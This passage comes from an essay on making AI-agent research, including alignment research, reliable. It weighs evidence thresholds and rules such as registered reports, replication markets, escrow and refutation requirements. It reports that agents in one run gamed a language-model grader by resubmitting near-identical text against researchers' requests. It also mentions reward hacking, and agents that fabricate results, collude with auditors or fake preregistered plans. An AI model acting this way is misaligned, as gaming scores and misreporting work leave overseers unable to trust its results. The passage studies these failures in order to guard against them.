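| One positive study, and a second by an agent that would repeat half of the first one's false positives | 0.74 |
| One positive study that an AI critic passed after reading the logs and code | 0.85 |
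| Two independent positive studies | 0.97 |

Only two independent studies reach 90%. A second study is enough only if it repeats no more than about 16% of the first study's false positives. Copies of one model could easily repeat more than that, particularly if they make the same mistake about what the test measures.

The ratio of nine is an illustration, and the right figure depends on what the laboratory does with the method. If the laboratory adds a useless but harmless method to its training and remains just as cautious about the model, it loses little besides computing time. If it drops other safeguards because it trusts the method, the ratio could be far higher, and at 99 to 1 the threshold would be 99%.

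A laboratory in a race may also give too much weight to the losses from delay relative to the harm from a dangerous model. It would bear much of the losses itself, while other people would share the harm, so it has a reason to accept weaker evidence than would be best for everyone.

### Research without a clear score

Both Anthropic studies gave agents problems that a computer could score. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts agree on the answer, and fuzzy otherwise. Raising the PGR on a fixed dataset is a crisp task, but deciding whether a high PGR between two small models indicates that people could supervise a superhuman model is a fuzzy one. The value of this work for safety depends on the answer.

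Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors on fuzzy tasks to be harder to catch than people's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model for hidden motives might give the test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

Even sound studies can mislead when combined. Suppose a laboratory thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies all give reassuring results. Each study had a 90% chance of doing so if the model is safe and a 50% chance if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the probability that the model is safe rises to 99.7%. If they all depend on one assumption and would always give the same result, they count as a single study, and the probability is only 64%. This dependence is more likely when agents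 share a model and tend to use the same method. Debate between AI systems might help people judge the individual studies, but Bowkis and colleagues say that existing versions have no good way to combine studies that share errors.

One of Arcadia's runs shows how badly a score can work for a fuzzy task. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post on how Claude influences AI safety researchers, and language models graded the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had discovered that the same text could score from 3.0 to 5.75 on one part of the grading, so they kept resubmitting it, even after the researchers asked them to try something new. The researchers suspect this behavior was more likely because the assignment fixed the post's conclusion in advance.

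People still seem to contribute most on tasks that don't have a score yet. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that humans were pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from human ideas, but in their study people had already chosen and checked the benchmarks.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it has no verifiable sign of progress. Cotton-Barratt warns that if the available measures are poor enough, optimizing them could leave a model less aligned than training it the way researchers guess is best.

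### The case for speed

Slow research has risks too. AI models already help to build their successors, and Anthropic argues that alignment research has to keep pace. Agents can run far more experiments than people, at about $22 an hour in the weak-to-strong study, including model training. That frees researchers for the vaguer problems that most need human judgment. If more capable models are arriving so quickly that rejecting a good method does three times as much harm, the confidence threshold in the example falls from 90% to 75%.

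Cheap experiments can also help a laboratory meet a high threshold, because it can repeat a promising result on new datasets and with different models. For crisp problems, this is a strong argument for using many agents, if the laboratory spends some of the savings on those checks. The argument is weaker for fuzzy problems, where more experiments may just repeat the same misjudgment.

The advantage in speed may also shrink. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and agents would need many runs that long to learn whether a fix worked. Capabilities are often easier to measure, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly. Cotton-Barratt expects agents that can run alignment experiments to arrive anyway, because the work requires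 nearly the same skills as making AI more capable, and sees more value in giving those agents better things to measure.

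## Rules and rewards that could favor reliable work

Agents make experiments cheap to repeat, but a laboratory competing with others has little reason to run checks that might delay or overturn its own result. Journals have tried several rules that change these incentives for human scientists. Most rules researchers have designed for agents are still proposals.

### Making second place less costly

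One way to slow a priority race is to reduce the penalty for finishing second. *PLOS Biology* adopted such a policy in 2018, and the other journals from its nonprofit publisher, PLOS, followed in 2020, according to PLOS's *Making strides in research reporting* (2021). Editors will consider a paper even if another group published a closely related study up to six months before submission. Under PLOS's *Complementary Research* policy, a rival paper that appears after submission doesn't count against the submitted paper's novelty either, but the authors have to cite it and discuss how the results compare.

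The editors of eLife, a life-science journal, explain why they adopted a similar policy in *Beyond scoops to best practices*. Many of them knew researchers who had rushed to publish without all the necessary controls because they feared a rival would publish first. Since January 2023, eLife has published every paper it sends for review, together with the reviews, so a scoop can now hurt authors there only when editors choose which papers to send.

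There is little direct evidence for these policies. PLOS reports that the scooped studies its editors considered were thorough and of high quality, but that doesn't show whether scientists now take more care. Tiokhin and colleagues' model predicts that they would. Hill and Stein's data also suggest that journals could narrow the citation gap between winning and scooped papers, because most of it came from scooped papers appearing in less prominent journals.

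In the earlier example, a scientist choosing between six and 12 months of work does better to take 12 if the winner gets less than about 64% of the credit. Winners in Hill and Stein's data got 56%, but structural biologists expected them to get 71%. A well-publicized policy might reduce haste simply by correcting that belief.

Scoop protection lets researchers publish a result after a rival has reported it. A six-month window is reasonable when a human team needs a year to repeat a study, but an agent could read a new computational paper and produce a near copy the next day, in which case the policy would reward copying. Editors could ask for logs showing that the work began before the rival's paper appeared. Nobody has yet tested scoop protection on agents.

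### Accepting a study before anyone knows the result

A registered report removes the advantage of getting a positive result. Authors first send the journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. When the full paper arrives, reviewers check only whether the authors followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Two journals independently proposed the format in 2012 (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*). Over 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

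The best-known evidence comes from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021), which compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The gap doesn't measure how many standard papers are wrong. Researchers who know that a journal will publish any result may test riskier hypotheses, and those who choose the format may be more careful anyway. About half of the hypotheses in registered reports come from replications, which researchers may aim at findings they already doubt. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two standard papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses among the registered reports, but concluded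 that the causal effect remains to be established.

A positive-result rate of 96% looks too high even without a comparison. Suppose every study has a statistical power of 0.9, which some journals require for registered reports. If every hypothesis were true and researchers reported everything, only 90% of the results would be positive. With the same power and a false-positive rate of 0.05, honest reporting would produce a 44% rate if about 46% of the hypotheses were true. The positive predictive value (PPV) would then be about 0.94.

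Other comparisons favor registered reports. Chambers and Tzavella cite an analysis of 35 registered reports with open data and code. Researchers could recompute the published results for 57% of them, compared with 31% in an earlier analysis of regular articles. In another study, 353 researchers rated registered reports as much more rigorous than similar standard papers and equally novel and creative, according to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*.

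The main drawback is that reviewing the plan typically delays the start of research by several months. The format also doesn't suit purely exploratory work. Authors can cheat by running the study first and then submitting a "plan" for it. This is risky for a human team that has to hide months of laboratory work, but easy for an agent analyzing public data. An operator who logs every run can detect it. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule in their alignment study, which required agents to commit to each method in writing before testing it.

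### Betting on which findings will replicate

A funder that can't afford to repeat every study could use a market to choose which ones to repeat. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents roughly means that traders give the finding a 30% chance of replicating.

In the earlier example with 1,000 hypotheses, 45 of the 125 positive findings were false. A funder with money for 25 replications would test about nine false findings if it chose at random. If it instead chose the 25 findings with the cheapest contracts, and 80% of those were false, it would test 20.

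Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite a 2015 study by Dreber and colleagues, among others, as evidence that prediction markets with human traders can predict which experiments will replicate, but note that these markets attract few participants and suffer from the traders' biases. They suggest having AI agents trade instead, and cite a 2022 study by Rajtmajer and colleagues in which varied groups of agents predicted replication outcomes accurately.

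The agents in a market would have to be varied, because a thousand copies of one model may provide little more information than one copy. An operator could also create many accounts to push up the price of its own finding. Tomašev and colleagues propose checking the identity of the institution behind each account. The market also needs some real replications to settle the bets, because otherwise traders would only be predicting each other's behavior.

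### How often someone has to check

A simple calculation shows how checking and penalties work together. Suppose a false claim earns its author 1 if nobody checks it and costs the author a penalty P if somebody does. If q is the share of claims that get checked, then:

Expected payoff = (1 − q) × 1 − q × P = 1 − q(1 + P)

The expected gain from a false claim is positive if q, the share of claims checked, is below 1/(1 + P), where P is the penalty as a multiple of the gain. When the penalty equals the gain, someone has to check more than half of all claims to deter false ones. The threshold falls to 10% when the penalty is nine times the gain and to 1% when it is 99 times the gain.

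The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false claim and never condemns a true one. It also assumes that authors know the checking rate, can't predict which claims will be checked, care only about their average payoff, and can't escape the penalty. Finally, it assumes that making a false claim takes no effort or money and that authors have no better use for their time. If honest work would earn 0.4 in the same time, checks only need to bring the average payoff of a false claim below 0.4 to deter it. With a penalty of nine, the checking rate needed then falls from 10% to 6%.

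Checks have to be more frequent if they miss some false claims. If a check exposes a share d of false claims, the checking rate has to exceed 1/(d(1 + P)). In Luo and colleagues' tests, an AI critic with access to logs and code caught 78% of flawed projects, which would raise the minimum checking rate from 10% to about 13%. But the critic also flagged 30% of sound projects. If researchers received the same penalty when their sound work was flagged, the expected payoff for a true claim would fall from 1 to about 0.62.

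Changing the penalty doesn't solve this problem. A larger penalty reduces the number of checks needed, but each false alarm then lowers the payoff by more, and the two effects cancel out. More accurate checks help. If a person reviewed every flagged project, confirmed all the real flaws and cleared nine tenths of the sound ones, the payoff for a true claim would rise to about 0.96.

A penalty meant to deter fraud can also punish honest researchers whose findings turn out to be false. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, 36% of the positive findings are false even though every researcher is honest. Suppose that perfect replications expose false findings and the penalty is nine. If more than about 28% of findings are checked, an honest researcher with a positive finding does better on average by keeping it secret. A heavy penalty should therefore require evidence of misconduct in the logs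 as well as a failed replication.

A fine changes an agent's behavior only if its operator responds to the fine or its training takes the fine into account. An operator who can abandon one account and open another will lose no more than the money in the first, which is one reason to collect a deposit beforehand.

### Holding payment until a replication succeeds

Tomašev and colleagues propose doing this through escrow, an account that neither side can touch until some condition is met. They imagine a market in which agents and laboratories earn money from their findings:

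1. An agent announces a discovery and starts to earn royalties or other payments from it.
2. A smart contract, which is a program that moves money automatically under agreed conditions, locks part of this income in escrow.
3. The market offers a bounty to an independent laboratory that tries to repeat or refute the finding.
4. If the replication succeeds, the contract releases the money. If it fails, researchers who built on the finding receive an automatic warning.

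The warnings could be as valuable as the payments, because human scientists often keep citing refuted work for years. Escrow also doesn't delay publication, so other researchers can use a finding while they wait for the replication.

The obvious way to cheat is for the claimant and the auditor to agree on a false confirmation and split the money. Tomašev and colleagues would assign auditors at random and hide from them both the claimant's identity and the other auditors' verdicts. Agents caught colluding would lose their reputation, their permissions and a deposit. If one auditor in five would take a bribe, a claimant who gets one random auditor has a 20% chance of finding a willing partner. Requiring three auditors to agree lowers that chance to 0.8% but triples the cost of replication.

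Assigning auditors at random doesn't help if they are copies of the claimant's model, since they could confirm its mistakes even if no one bribes them. Hiding the claimant's identity will also be difficult once the finding is public.

If the contract locks only half of the income, a false claim still earns the other half, even if every replication fails. The auditor's fee should be the same whatever the result, since a bonus for either outcome would encourage the auditor to find it. Even an honest replication with a power of 0.8 will fail for one true finding in five. Allowing a second attempt would cut that to one in 25 but would nearly double the share of false findings that pass, from 5% to about 10%.

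Escrow suits discoveries that make money, such as drugs and materials. It has little effect on theorems or basic psychology findings that earn no royalties. In laboratory science, the contract also requires proof that the replication took place. Tomašev and colleagues suggest instruments that sign their measurements cryptographically, but acknowledge that people might still tamper with a sensor or supply the wrong sample. They haven't tested the scheme.

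### Rewarding reproductions and failures

In the contests that Oyama and colleagues propose, agents post their models, settings and scores in a shared workspace. When a second agent gets the same result under the same conditions, both earn a reward. The first agent therefore benefits from explaining its work clearly enough for a rival to repeat it. Agents can also see what others have tried and avoid using computing time to repeat it.

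Oyama and colleagues warn that agents might submit many fabricated results, or that a submitter and a reproducer might collude. Collusion would be especially easy for an operator who enters two agents. If running an experiment twice costs 2 in total and each agent earns 2 from the reproduction, the operator profits by 2 even if nobody needs the result.

Repeating a result under the same conditions exposes invented numbers and missing instructions, but it misses other errors. If an agent picked the most favorable of 100 analyses, anyone who runs the same code on the same data will get the same answer. A reward for reproducing the result on new data would be more useful, though more expensive.

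Oyama and colleagues suggest letting software adjust the reward formula over time by learning from earlier contests. This is still only a proposal, but it could improve on rules that people write by hand. The software would need a measure of success, and if that measure were the number of successful reproductions, the software might learn to reward trivial results.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to pay for negative results, which agents can write up with almost no effort. Each institution would publish a coded fingerprint of every experiment it runs. An agent planning a similar experiment would learn that someone had tried it and could pay to see the result. Readers might also be able to count how many attempts lay behind a reported success.

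But paying for negative results gives people a reason to produce them. In Tiokhin and colleagues' model, larger rewards for negative results led scientists to run smaller studies. Tomašev and colleagues foresee institutions running meaningless experiments to collect fees, or recording false failures to steer rivals away from a good idea. They would therefore require anyone selling a negative result to leave a deposit, which the seller would lose if an audit found fraud. They concede that this favors rich institutions, which can more easily afford to lock up money.

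### Committing before the model exists

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. That condition fails when researchers use a language model to measure something, because they can run it as often as they like before registering a plan. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a diet program works and uses a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less. The researcher can reword the instructions until the results show an effect, then report only that version. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists similar choices that researchers can make in experiments with agents as participants, including the model, prompt and sampling settings.

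*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to using a model that hasn't been released yet. They develop their procedure on current models, then register it along with rules for which future models qualify. They run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released. They can't have tuned their instructions to that model, and instructions that produce a false result on one model often don't produce it on the next.

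To test this, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days with no diet program in between. They tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model using it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as lower in calories at least 53% of the time instead of the expected 50%.

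| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Hacks that also worked on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Share of all usable model–setup combinations that were hacks | 12% | 24% |

The last row, calculated from the published results, helps explain the others. In the diary task, a setup that had misled one model was hardly more likely than any other to mislead the next. The protocol removed nearly all the benefit of searching, and the remaining successes were mostly errors allowed by a lenient threshold. That threshold was 53%, while a conventional significance test with 100 pairs would require 59%. In the review task, setups that had misled one model misled the next about twice as often as the overall rate would predict, so some instructions do mislead successive models.

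Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven setups that had hacked the previous model, six failed on the new one. The protocol didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting real effects they had added to the diary data.

A cheat could register many setups in secret and publish only the one that worked. If each has a 27% chance of carrying over, independently of the others, five registrations give about an 80% chance that at least one does. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or eventually making every registration public. Cheats could also name only one company's models, but at least half of the hacks still failed when Thomas and colleagues restricted the comparison that way.

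The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days, which is short compared with the months a registered report can add. The protocol helps only when a language model does the measuring, so it wouldn't have stopped Miao and colleagues' agents from searching through analyses of a fixed survey. Thomas and colleagues recommend building it into autonomous research systems, but their experiment tested models that label text, not agents that choose their own analyses.

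### Requiring an attempt at refutation

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that authors who use agents to analyze existing data should publish their best attempt to prove themselves wrong. Authors have long skipped such tests because they take time, but an agent can quickly attack an analysis as well as produce one. Journals would require a package of code and data that reviewers can run, and reviewers would have their own agents try to refute the main claim. The package would give AI critics the access to files they needed in Luo and colleagues' tests.

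As a demonstration, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first agent estimated that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each extra 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no effect (p = 0.855).

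These results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval is −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found a less precise analysis but no evidence against the effect.

A refutation standard could fail in the same way. Authors could satisfy it with weak tests that their claim is almost certain to survive, and a hostile reviewer could "refute" a true claim with a study too imprecise to detect it. Reporting the statistical power of each attempt would expose both problems. An m-value, which places a result among many other sound analyses of the same data, would also be harder to manipulate than a few tests the author chose.

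Some evidence suggests that agents can do this work. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a 2025 system by Huang and colleagues that designs a series of tests for a hypothesis. POPPER converts each test result into an e-value, a number that averages no more than 1 if there is no effect, and multiplies the e-values together. If there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the agent runs. E-values of 2, 4 and 3 would pass that threshold, since their product is 24. In a comparison with bioinformaticians who had PhD-level training, POPPER did about as well in a fraction of the time.

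But POPPER used only existing databases, and it sometimes mistook a statistical association for evidence of a biological mechanism. Fa and Culjak argue that agents should also design new experiments that could distinguish between rival explanations. In biology, those experiments would cost far more than another analysis.

### Who pays, and how long it takes

| Rule | Main problem it addresses | Who bears the cost | Delay | Evidence from AI |
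|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoop protection | Rushing to beat a rival | Journals that review overlapping papers | None | None |
| Registered reports | Selective reporting | Reviewers, and authors who wait | Several months before the study | Agents followed fixed plans in one alignment study |
| Replication markets | Checking the wrong findings | Whoever funds the trading and replications | None for authors | Early forecasting tests |
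| Escrow | Earning money from false claims | The claimant | Delays payment, not publication | None |
| Rewards for reproduction | Results that others can't repeat | The contest's organizer | Little | None |
| Registering for the next model | Tuning a model to give the desired answer | Authors who wait | About ten days | Tests on 20 models |
| Refutation attempts | One-sided analysis | Authors and reviewers | Short for existing data, long for new experiments | A two-agent demonstration and POPPER |

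The rules that burden authors the least mostly have the least evidence from AI. Experimenters have also tested a few simpler measures on agents, including limits on submissions and warnings from honest agents. The limits curbed reward hacking only when they were extremely strict, and the warnings worked best before a cheat had gained acceptance.

Checking benefits everyone who relies on a finding, but usually only one person or institution pays for it. If a check costs as much as the original study, checking 10% of claims adds 10% to a field's research costs, and checking half adds 50%. Larger penalties reduce the number of checks needed but make mistakes in checking more harmful. Agents could make it affordable to check most important claims in computational work, though this helps only if the checkers don't share the authors' errors.

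If only one laboratory adopts a rule that slows its work, it may lose to its rivals. Even ten days is a long time when OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes proof in less than four. The organizer of a contest or swarm can impose the same rule on every entrant, because it controls the rewards and the record of what each agent did. No one has that control over rival companies, but journals, funders and prize committees could refuse to recognize a result until someone independent has checked it.
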